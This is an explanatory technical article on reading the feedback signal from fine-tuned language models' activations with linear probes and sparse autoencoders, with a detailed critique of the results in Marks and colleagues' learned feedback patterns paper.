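# Recovering the feedback signal from the activations of fine-tuned language models

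## What is the feedback signal, and what does it mean to read it from activations?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, so that its replies suit its users. Much of this fine-tuning uses a feedback signal, which consists of people's labels for which of two replies they prefer, or scores that a program gives each reply. Training then makes the well-rated replies more probable.

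It is hard to tell from the model's replies alone what it learned from the feedback signal, because quite different lessons can produce the same good behaviour on familiar prompts. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) started this line of work by training small extra models, called probes, to predict the feedback signal from those activations.

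### Preference pairs and scores

The feedback signal usually comes from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two replies, and a label for the reply somebody preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The rejected reply suggests telling the professor that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

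Most pairs are less clear-cut. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed. The labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply, and the usual way to get one from pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that

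P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming a judge who perceives each reply's score plus a random error and picks the reply with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking a reply is exactly the logistic function of its lead in score.

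The predicted preference between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference. Scores for replies to different prompts are therefore not strictly comparable, which matters when grading a probe.

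Developers train a reward model to score replies that nobody has compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the most common design, in which developers take a language model and add a weighted sum that turns its final internal vector into one score. Training then adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's.

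### How fine-tuning uses the signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes the language model to earn high scores from the reward model without drifting far from where it began. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a reply that π writes, and π_ref is the starting model, a copy of the network from just before this fine-tuning. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over replies that the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable fine-tuning has made each reply. The constant β sets the price of drifting. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of the field's two main tuning methods, mostly used β = 0.05. Take a reply of 100 tokens, and suppose fine-tuning has made each token about a tenth more probable. The log ratio is then roughly 10, and the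 reply pays half a point of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging this price: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it trained on, and without a penalty the tuned model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

Ouyang and colleagues optimised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty and adjusts the model's weights so that replies which did better than expected become more probable. The expectation comes from another network, the value model, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Ouyang and colleagues start the value model as a copy of the reward model, as does *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

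Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same penalised objective but trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a reward model, a value model or the loop of generating and scoring replies. Each step raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The reward is implicit in how far fine-tuning has moved the probability of each reply. A probe can therefore be checked against a number for every reply under PPO, but only against the label of which reply won under DPO. Lambert reports that PPO-style methods perform slightly better in several controlled comparisons, though developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler.

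In practice, training recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, runs instruction tuning on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds. A "starting model" may therefore have been trained on a good deal of feedback before the fine-tuning under study begins.

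### What there is to read

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. One block of the stack therefore does this:

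h_new = h_old + a + m.

The term a comes from an attention layer, which carries information from other tokens. The term m comes from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each token position separately. The stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. It may be a few hundred numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many internal units (neurons) as the stream has numbers.

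"Activations" is the general word for all of these vectors. A researcher has to choose whether to use the stream or the MLP layers, and at what depth and token. For a judgement on a whole reply, the last token is the natural choice because attention can collect information there from everything before it. Reward models usually compute their score from the last token too. The main alternative is to average the activations over all the tokens of the reply.

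A single number in the residual stream doesn't necessarily mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole coordinate system, along with the weight matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Directions are better candidates for carrying meaning, and we can measure how far a vector extends along a direction with a weighted sum of its entries.

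### The linear probe

That weighted sum is all a linear probe consists of:

s = w·h + b.

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study the role of each layer in a network. The researcher runs texts through the frozen language model, stores the activation vectors, and fits only w and b, so the probe can use only information already in the activations. A reward model ends in the same formula, but its training also changes the network underneath.

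How to fit the weights depends on the labels. With yes-or-no labels the standard choice is logistic regression, which treats σ(s) as the probability of a "yes" and adjusts w and b to make the true labels as probable as possible. Preference pairs fit the same mould if the probe scores both replies and σ(s_A − s_B) serves as the probability that A wins. The constant b then cancels, and what remains is Bradley-Terry with a probe in place of the reward model. Where the feedback is a graded number y, ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

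Σ (s_i − y_i)² + λ‖w‖².

The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples could fit chance patterns in the sample.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0. Reply A produces h = (1.0, 0.2), and reply B produces h = (0.4, 0.6).

- Score of A: 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70
- Score of B: 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.02
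- Probability that A is preferred: σ(0.70 − 0.02) = σ(0.68) ≈ 0.66

The loss is −log 0.66, or about 0.41, if the labeler preferred A, and about 1.09 if the labeler preferred B. If the label is A, a training step moves w along the difference between the two vectors, (0.6, −0.4), in proportion to the remaining error of 0.34. With a step size of 1, the new weights are about (1.00, −0.63), and the probability for A rises to 0.70. Training repeats this over thousands of pairs until the weights settle.

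A bigger probe, such as a small neural network, will often score higher. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) sets out the standard worry that a large probe may learn the task by itself, so that its score reflects its own training more than anything in the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a test of this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomly assigned labels that could only be memorised. Unlike linear probes, non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones.

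Pimentel and colleagues, whom Belinkov also discusses, take the opposite view, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. They have a point if the question is whether the information is there in any form. But studies of the feedback signal usually need to know whether it is in a form that the model's own layers could pick up. Those layers take their input from the residual stream by linear projection (weighted sums), so a linear probe matches them more closely.

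### Measuring how well a probe does

Pair accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the probe gives the preferred reply the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is less obvious because the labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If we assume, as a simplification, that each labeler independently reports one shared verdict correctly with the same probability on every pair, that probability would have to be about 84%. A probe that read the shared verdict perfectly would then score only about 84% against any one labeler's choices.

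AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits single items with yes-or-no labels. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive item scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Accuracy is harder to interpret because its baseline depends on the share of positive items. If 90% of the items are positive, a probe that labels every item positive has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

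Pair accuracy and AUROC can differ for the same probe. Suppose a probe scores the preferred and rejected replies 0.9 and 0.8 on one prompt, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. Pair accuracy is 100% because the preferred reply scores higher on both prompts. AUROC is 0.75 because it also compares replies across prompts, and the preferred reply at 0.3 scores below the rejected one at 0.8. Preference labels don't fix the zero point for each prompt, so such a gap doesn't necessarily mean the probe is flawed.

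Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures how well a probe recovers graded rewards. It is the share of item pairs that the probe puts in the same order as the true reward, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 at chance. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.1 means the probe orders only 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

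### Four things a probe might be reading

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to write positive film reviews, and a probe on its activations predicts the reward well. The probe may have found the reward itself, meaning a quantity inside the model that follows the reward function in detail, including its quirks. Or it may have found a concept that the reward tracks, such as positive sentiment. The two differ where the reward function is crude. Marks and colleagues rewarded text by adding up fixed human ratings of single words, so "great" earns the same points in "a great film" as in "far from a great film". A quantity that follows the reward would credit the word in both phrases, unlike one that follows sentiment. The two agree on nearly all ordinary reviews, so testing the probe on those won't show which one it found. The model may also have represented sentiment before it received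 any feedback, since knowing whether a review is favourable helps predict its next word.

The probe might instead have picked up the model's expectation of reward, or value. Lambert describes reward as how good the whole answer is, and value as "How much reward remains from here?" After the words "I expected to hate this film, but", the text so far would score badly, but an estimate of value would already be high because the likely continuation scores well. At the last token of a finished reply, reward and value are the same apart from the penalty term, because there is nothing left to predict. Only a probe that reads partway through a reply could therefore distinguish them. A tuned model also may not contain a value estimate at all. PPO needs one, but the recipe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trains a separate value model for this, and DPO never computes one.

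The strongest interpretation is that the probe has found a goal the model pursues. Such a goal would steer what the model writes across many situations, so if the usual way of getting a positive review were blocked, the model would find another way.

Predicting the reward, or a concept such as sentiment, from a model's activations does not show that the model has it as a goal. Belinkov's main objection to probing is that the probe is added only after the model has been trained, so its accuracy does not show that the model uses what the probe found. He cites an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. Even a property that the model does use may not be a goal. A model could use a sentiment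 direction only to keep a review's tone consistent, whether the review is scathing or glowing.

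## How is a probe for the feedback signal built?

Marks and colleagues built their probes in 2023 and 2024 on models of 70 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. They first fine-tuned a model on a feedback signal they knew exactly. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few features, on the layers that changed most. Finally, they measured how far the activations for good and bad texts were from those for neutral texts, and fit a linear model to these distances.

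### What the probe is supposed to find

The name for the target changed during the project. The forum post *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation* and the first version of the paper, *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), used the term "reward model". This was confusing because the separate network that scores replies during RLHF is also called a reward model. The team was instead studying a model of the reward that the tuned language model may have absorbed, which they later called the implicit reward model. This name is easy to confuse with the implicit reward of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues compute from output probabilities, not activations.

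The final name is "learned feedback pattern". The team's code repository is still called *Interpreting Reward Models*, after the old name, but it cites the paper as *Probing Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. The title of the version at the 2024 NeurIPS conference has "Interpreting" instead of "Probing".

Marks and colleagues define learned feedback patterns in terms of H(X, θ), the activations that a model with weights θ computes for an input X. The patterns are the differences in H(X, θ) that fine-tuning causes and that improve the model's outputs as measured by the fine-tuning loss.

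The probe tests neither condition. The researchers fit it to the tuned model's activations alone, so it can use information that was already there before fine-tuning. In their forum post, Marks and colleagues considered a design closer to the definition, an autoencoder that takes in one model's activations and reconstructs the other's on the same text. They hoped this would produce a dictionary of differences between the two models, but the published probes don't use this design.

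### The three fine-tuning tasks

In the first task, the model completes the openings of film reviews from IMDb, a film website, and earns reward for positive words. The word values come from VADER, a sentiment lexicon. Ten people rated each word from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the lexicon lists the average. For a text s, the reward is

Reward(s) = clip( (1/5) · Σ V(token), −10, +10 ),

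where V is the word's rating, the sum runs over all the tokens in the text, and "clip" cuts off anything beyond ±10. Take the sentence "A great cast, but the plot was weak and the ending boring." Three of its words have ratings:

- great: 3.1 / 5 = 0.62
- weak: −1.9 / 5 = −0.38
- boring: −1.3 / 5 = −0.26

The total is −0.02, so this sentence's reward is close to zero. A text would need the word "great" seventeen times to reach the upper limit. Marks and colleagues chose the limits and the divisor of 5 by trial and error to keep high rewards from disrupting the training.

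The script scores the opening and the completion together, so the model's reward also depends on words it didn't write. Apart from the effect of clipping, this shifts the reward of every completion of the same opening by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one gets the higher reward.

This reward is useful here, though nobody would use it in a real product, because the correct answer is a table with an entry for each word. If the tuned model has learned the reward, a researcher can try to rebuild the table from the model's activations and compare the two versions word by word. An ordinary reward model has no such table to compare against.

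Marks and colleagues used PPO to train three small open models on this task: Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m. The number in each name is the model's parameter count in millions. They set β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model, to 0.5.

The other two tasks are closer to how developers tune models. Both use DPO on the same three models plus Gemma-2b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with about 2 billion parameters. One task uses HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic in which the preferred reply is the more helpful and harmless one. The other uses toxic-dpo, a dataset in which the preferred reply is the more toxic one. Each DPO run took 5,000 steps and about six hours on a single GPU.

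The toxicity task is a sensible addition. A model's ordinary training text and most of its feedback push it toward politeness, so the starting model is unlikely to have been trained on a signal that rewards toxicity. However, neither DPO task has a word table, so the probes there only classify feedback as positive or negative.

### Choosing the layers

Marks and colleagues compare each layer's weights before and after fine-tuning. In the first version of their paper, they measure a layer's change by adding up the Euclidean distances between its corresponding weight or bias arrays. They keep only the five MLP layers with the largest totals because, they argue, anything the model learned from the feedback must be encoded in weights that changed, so an autoencoder isn't worthwhile for layers that barely changed.

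The argument is reasonable but loose. A layer whose own weights stayed the same can still produce different activations because the layers below it changed, and a large change in weights may have nothing to do with the reward. The method keeps five layers, which excludes only one of the six in Pythia-70m, the smallest model. The selection matters more in Pythia-160m, which has twelve layers. The layers that changed most were largely the deeper ones.

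### The sparse autoencoder

The next step addresses superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. However, each number in the activations then mixes several features, so the weights of a probe on those numbers are hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It takes an activation vector x and computes

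f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D f.

The encoder weights W_E and the constants b_E turn x into a list of feature strengths f. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. The decoder weights W_D then rebuild the activation as x̂, a sum of feature directions weighted by their strengths. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by α. Marks and colleagues mostly use α = 0.001, so a feature with strength 2 adds 0.002 to the loss. Switching that feature on lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.002. If α is too small, nearly every feature stays on and nobody can say what any of them means. If α is too large, the reconstruction is poor.

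The autoencoders also have tied weights, which means W_D is W_E with its rows and columns swapped. Each autoencoder is trained on 75,000 examples.

Two autoencoders are trained for each chosen layer, a small one with n features and a large one with 2n, where n is the length of the activation vector. The sizes are 512 and 1,024 for Pythia-70m, and 768 and 1,536 for Pythia-160m. Since n equals the width of the residual stream in these models, the "MLP activations" in the paper are presumably the MLP layer's output and not its internal neurons, which are four times as numerous.

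The probe takes its input only from the small autoencoder, which is an odd choice given the motivation. If superposition means that a model packs more than n features into n dimensions, a dictionary with n entries can't list them all. The autoencoders also did worse on the layers that had changed most, which is where they were needed. In a side experiment on Pythia-160m, the normalised reconstruction error was 0.053 for those layers and 0.023 for the lowest layers.

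The researchers use the large autoencoder as a check, because different training runs produce different dictionaries and a feature that appears in both the small and the large one is more likely to be real. They look for pairs of decoder directions with high cosine similarity (directions that point nearly the same way), show GPT-4 the activations of the best-matched features, and ask it to describe each feature. GPT-4 then labels each description as relevant or irrelevant to the fine-tuning task. The researchers can then test whether the relevant features tend to be active when the probe predicts strongly positive feedback.

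### Does the probe get the features or the reconstruction?

The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the probe's input is the reconstruction x̂ or the feature values f. In the formulas, the input is the autoencoder's output, x̂, which the text calls a "condensed" representation. But x̂ has as many entries as x, and because it is a sum of several feature directions, it generally has few zeros, so the description "sparse" fits f much better. A caption also says that the logistic probe received "sparse autoencoder features". In an earlier revision, Marks and colleagues refer to "reconstructed MLP activations" and then, a sentence or so later, take the value of every feature. The size of the input doesn't show which one they used, since f and x̂ both have n entries.

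The formulas favour the reconstruction, and so does the earlier revision's heading for the method. For the accuracy of a linear probe it makes little difference, as one line of algebra shows:

w·x̂ = w·(W_D f) = (W_Dᵀ w)·f.

Any weighted sum of the reconstruction is also a weighted sum of the features, with different weights. For the small autoencoder, W_D is square, and if it is also invertible, the reverse is true. A linear probe can then compute the same outputs from either input.

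The choice between f and x̂ as the probe's input affects how easy the probe is to interpret. Each weight belongs to one feature if the input is f, but to a coordinate of the activation space if the input is x̂, so the researcher has to translate it back into features. The choice also affects the distances in the next step, because two texts can be close together in x̂ and further apart in f.

### Positive, neutral and negative texts

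The researchers train the probe on texts that differ in the feedback they would receive and in as little else as possible. They use triples of one positive, one neutral and one negative text, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".

The triples for the sentiment task are made by finding words from the VADER lexicon in the IMDb test reviews and swapping in other words that are positive, neutral or negative. The context before each swapped word stays the same.

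Single words are not enough for the two DPO tasks, so the researchers have Meta's LLaMA-3-8b grade entries from the HH-RLHF test set for toxicity, dangerousness and bias on a scale of 1 to 5. They then generate positive, neutral or negative rewrites, depending on the grade. Marks and colleagues don't say what model wrote the rewrites, but it may also have been LLaMA-3-8b. For the toxicity task, they swap the positive and negative examples because that task rewards toxicity.

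The HH-RLHF fine-tuning data reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the probe's grades concern only harm. A tuned model could have learned a great deal about which answers are helpful, but these triples aren't designed to reveal it.

### Activation deltas

The researchers then run each text through the tuned model, pass the activations at each of the five layers through the autoencoder, and join the five results into one vector. This vector has 5 × 512 = 2,560 numbers for Pythia-70m and 3,840 for Pythia-160m.

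In the sentiment task, the paper uses only the activations at the rated word. In the example, these are the activations at "great", "okay" and "awful", each preceded by "That movie was". In the DPO tasks, it averages over all the tokens of the text, because the feedback may not depend on any single token. The paper doesn't explain how it matches tokens when two rewrites have different lengths.

The activation delta is the distance between a text and its neutral counterpart, added up over the layers:

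Δ⁺ = Σ ‖â(x⁺) − â(x⁰)‖,  Δ⁻ = −Σ ‖â(x⁻) − â(x⁰)‖.

Here â is the autoencoder's version of the activations at one layer, and x⁺, x⁰ and x⁻ are the positive, neutral and negative texts. A distance can't be negative, so the minus sign in Δ⁻ doesn't come from the model. The experimenters put it there because they know which text is the negative one. (The paper's notation then adds a second minus sign when it builds the training set. The probes' predictions for negative words are mostly negative, so this looks like a slip in the write-up.)

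A toy example with one layer and two numbers shows what the delta captures. Suppose "okay" produces (1.0, 1.0), "great" produces (1.6, 1.8), and "awful" produces (2.2, 0.5).

- Distance from "okay" to "great": √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, so the delta is +1.0
- Distance from "okay" to "awful": √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3, so the delta is −1.3

If "great" had produced (0.4, 0.2), which lies in exactly the opposite direction from "okay", its delta would still be +1.0. The delta measures how much the activations moved, but not in which direction.

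Replacing one word with another also changes more than the sentiment. "Marvelous" is rarer than "good", and that alone could put it further from "okay". Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is why they fit a linear regression on the deltas. They argue that over many varied triples, the only consistent difference between the texts should be the sentiment, so the regression should pick that up and ignore the rest. This works for accidental differences that cancel out, but not for a difference that regularly goes along with the label, such as a writing habit of the person or model that produced the toxic rewrites.

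### Fitting the probe

For the sentiment task, the probe is a linear regression that predicts a positive or negative word's signed delta from its joined vector. The researchers rescale the deltas to the reward's range, run the fitted probe on words from the VADER lexicon, and compare its predictions with the human ratings using Kendall's tau. Tau depends only on the order of the words, so the rescaling can't affect it.

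Training uses the human ratings only to sort words into positive, neutral and negative. The probe has to learn whether "great" (3.1) should score above "good" (1.9) from the size of the distances. A probe that gets a word's sign right has therefore reproduced a distinction that the experimenters supplied. Only the ranking of words with the same sign tests whether the model's activations carry the finer grades of the reward, and the first probes did far less well on that ranking.

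For the two DPO tasks, the probe is a two-class logistic regression. Marks and colleagues label each vector as positive or negative according to its averaged delta. Since the sign of the delta comes from the text's place in the triple, the label shows whether the text is a positive or a negative rewrite. This task differs from ranking the two replies in a preference pair and is probably much easier, because the rewrites are deliberately made to differ, while real replies may differ only slightly in quality.

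### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

Marks and colleagues used autoencoders to make the probe easier to interpret. With named features, they could check whether a probe for positive reviews relied on features for praise or on unrelated ones, such as features for hyphenated words. They didn't claim that the autoencoders made the probe more accurate, and they state that training on the raw activations would still support their main claims. They concede that autoencoders can learn features that aren't in the model or that combine several others.

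An autoencoder could in principle help or hurt a probe. It can't add information about the text, because the features f and the reconstruction x̂ are both computed from the activations x, and a probe on x̂ loses whatever the reconstruction misses. But it could make the probe easier to train. If one feature happens to represent rudeness, a probe for rudeness needs only one weight, and fifty labelled examples may be enough to find it. A probe on raw activations would have to learn hundreds of weights from the same fifty examples.

 

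Kantamneni and colleagues examine sparse probing across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Some of the datasets are so easy that good and poor probes score about the same. On one, all reported scores lie between 0.99 and 1. On a harder dataset, the scores range from 0.55 to 0.86, so a real difference between probes can show.

These are general datasets, not tests of the feedback signal. In more closely related work, researchers have built reward models that compute their score from autoencoder features, and some of these match conventional reward models with far fewer trained parameters. This doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributes, because a plain linear probe also has very few parameters. The fair comparison is with a linear probe on the same model's raw activations.

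A linear probe on raw activations is currently a better starting point for recovering the feedback signal than a probe on autoencoder features. It takes less compute, avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and is the baseline that an autoencoder probe would have to beat. An autoencoder is still worth training to find out which features the probe responds to, as long as the researcher checks those features against the model itself.

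## What did the first probes recover?

The sentiment probes could usually distinguish rewarded words from penalised ones, but could barely rank words by how much reward each received. The probes for the two DPO tasks separated good texts from bad ones almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than the sentiment result, because a model that had learned nothing from the feedback could probably have produced the same separation.

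### The sentiment task

The table shows how well each sentiment probe's predictions matched the ratings in the VADER lexicon. As a baseline, Marks and colleagues tested an untrained probe with random weights. The shares of word pairs are calculated from Kendall's tau, ignoring ties.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Word pairs in the right order | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
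|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 52.1% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 54.7% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 51.2% | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 | 48.2% | – | – |

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the predictions had nothing to do with the ratings. Chance could easily explain the results for Pythia-70m and GPT-Neo-125m. The result for Pythia-160m passes the usual threshold of 0.05, even after multiplying the p-value by three to allow for the three models tested. Marks and colleagues call this result "strongly significant" and later refer to it as a high correlation, but it isn't high, since the probe orders only about 55% of word pairs correctly.

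The untrained probe is also a weak baseline. Its random weights contain no information about sentiment, so outperforming it shows that training the probe had an effect, but not that fine-tuning the language model did.

The probes seem to recover the signs much better than the ranks. Even the worst probe gives 76% of positive words a positive score and 84% of negative words a negative one. Marks and colleagues take this as support for their view that the probes have found the reward's rough outline, and that the correlations are low because of its fine grading. But the experimenters supplied the signs in training, so the probes only had to extend the pattern to other words.

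### The signs and the ranks don't fit together

The sign accuracies are too high to be consistent with the correlations reported beside them. Suppose the test uses 100 positive and 100 negative words, which makes 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word. The probe for Pythia-70m gets the sign right for about 81% of the positive words and 92% of the negative ones, so it gets both signs right in about 7,500 of the pairs. In those pairs, the positive word must score higher.

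In the worst case, if the probe orders all of the other 2,500 mixed pairs wrongly, correctly ordered mixed pairs still outnumber wrongly ordered ones by 5,000. The 9,900 pairs of words with the same sign add nothing to this surplus if their order is random. Tau is then 5,000 divided by all 19,900 pairs, or about 0.25, which is six times the reported 0.042. If the uncertain mixed pairs split evenly between right and wrong, tau would be about 0.37.

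The same worst-case calculation gives at least 0.25 for Pythia-160m and 0.14 for GPT-Neo-125m. The reported values are 0.093 and 0.023.

An unbalanced word list could shrink the gap, since it would contain fewer mixed pairs, and Marks and colleagues say their training data were highly imbalanced. But to bring tau down to 0.042, about 96% of the test words would need to have the same sign, and the paper's p-values suggest a more even mix. When there is no real relationship, the standard error of tau is about 2/(3√n) for n words, so tau and its p-value together give a rough estimate of n. For Pythia-160m, this gives about 310 words in the main test and about 130 in a separate test on negative words. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, around 40% of the words were negative, and the worst-case tau is still about 0.24.

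The remaining possibility is that the probe ranks words of the same sign in reverse order. For this to be true of Pythia-160m, tau among the positive words would have to be about −0.5, which is hard to believe when the probe gets their signs right.

Most likely, the sign accuracies and the correlations come from different word lists or different versions of the probe, or one set of figures contains a mistake. The paper doesn't discuss the mismatch. Neither set of numbers is safe to rely on by itself until somebody reruns the test.

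### What thirty words show

The paper also lists the individual predictions for thirty words from GPT-Neo-125m. They make 435 pairs, which can be sorted by hand:

| Type of pair | Right order | Wrong order | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive, one negative | 214 | 9 | 1 |
| Both positive | 48 | 54 | 18 |
| Both negative | 52 | 32 | 7 |

The surplus of correctly ordered pairs gives a tau of about 0.50. Marks and colleagues describe the words as a random sample, but the same probe's tau on the lexicon is 0.023. Most random samples of thirty words would give a tau within about 0.13 of that figure, so 0.50 would be very unlikely.

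The list doesn't look random, though. Most of its thirty words belong to adjacent pairs of opposites, such as "eagerly" and "reluctantly", "friend" and "foe", "won" and "lost", and "masterpiece" and "disaster". Such pairs make the signs unusually easy to get right. The list may be a fair illustration of the probe at its best, but it doesn't show how the probe does on the lexicon.

Nearly all the success comes from the mixed pairs. Among the positive words, the probe gets slightly more pairs wrong than right. It gives "masterpiece" and "eagerly" the same score, 1.3, although their ratings are 3.1 and 1.6. "Reluctantly", rated −0.4, gets 1.7, the same score as "best". The probe does somewhat better on the negative words, but the sample is small.

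Marks and colleagues ran a larger test of ranking within one sign, using only negative words. The correlations were 0.02 for Pythia-70m (p = 0.73), 0.104 for Pythia-160m (p = 0.081) and 0.097 for GPT-Neo-125m (p = 0.078). In a preprint version of the paper, they reported "significant correlation in two of the three tested models", but none of the p-values is below 0.05. They dropped the claim from the conference version.

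These two results are suggestive at most, and they aren't independent, because both probes had to match ratings from the same lexicon. The figure for GPT-Neo-125m also makes the main results more puzzling. The model's tau is 0.097 on negative words alone but only 0.023 with positive words included, even though including them adds all the pairs of one positive and one negative word, which should be the easiest to order.

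### Did the probe fail, or did the model?

Marks and colleagues want to use the gap between a probe's predictions and the true feedback to measure how well the model learned that feedback. In the introduction, they use the example of the word "precious", which the lexicon rates as positive. If a probe predicts a negative score for it, they count this as a divergence between what the model learned and what the feedback rewarded. Their probe for GPT-Neo-125m did predict a negative score, −0.81, while the lexicon rating is 2.7.

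That could mean the model learned the wrong thing about "precious", or that the probe's prediction doesn't match what the model learned. The probe's training target, the activation delta, also reflects differences between words that are unrelated to reward, and the regression may fit that target poorly. The wrong prediction alone isn't enough to tell which of these caused it.

Marks and colleagues offer two explanations for the low correlations. A linear regression on five layers may be unable to recover such fine-grained rewards even if the model has learned the lexicon closely. In that case, the low correlations would be little evidence about what the model learned. Alternatively, the tuned models may never have learned the fine grades. To support this second explanation, the paper points to a plot for Pythia-160m, in which the probe's errors tend to be smaller for words that the tuned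 model writes more often.

One would expect this pattern if the model did learn from the reward. PPO rewards only text that the model writes, so the model learns almost nothing about words it never uses. The model can also earn a good deal of reward by using positive words more often than negative ones, without learning their exact ratings.

Yet common words also appear more often in a model's original training text, so the model probably represents them better even before fine-tuning. Rare words are more likely to be split into several tokens, which the researchers average over, and this may blur the result. Either effect could produce the same plot even if the model had learned nothing from the reward. The paper doesn't quantify the strength of the relationship.

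To check the probe, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model with the normal lexicon and another with a few ratings reversed, so that "precious" is penalised. If the probe's predictions changed only for the reversed words, its errors on other models would be more credible evidence of what those models learned.

### Why 99.9% accuracy says so little

For the two DPO tasks, Marks and colleagues report how often the probe correctly labels a text as positive or negative on a test set:

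| Model | Helpful and harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 99.92% | 99.88% |
| Pythia-160m | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 99.97% | 99.88% |

In the first probing experiments, the sign of each activation delta decides its label, and the experimenters set that sign themselves. The activations determine only the size of the delta, which the classifier discards. The labels therefore don't come from anything the model learned, although the experimenters conclude that probes can recover what a model learned from feedback using only five MLP layers.

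The table therefore measures whether a probe can tell positive rewrites from negative ones. A language model trained on a large part of the internet almost certainly represents the difference between a polite answer and an abusive one even before fine-tuning. If the rewrites also differ in some writing habit, the probe can use that difference on the test texts too, since they presumably came from the same rewriting process.

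The test contains no human preference labels. If it did, scores this high would be suspicious, because real preference labels are noisy and a probe that predicted them with 99.9% accuracy would also have to predict the labelers' mistakes.

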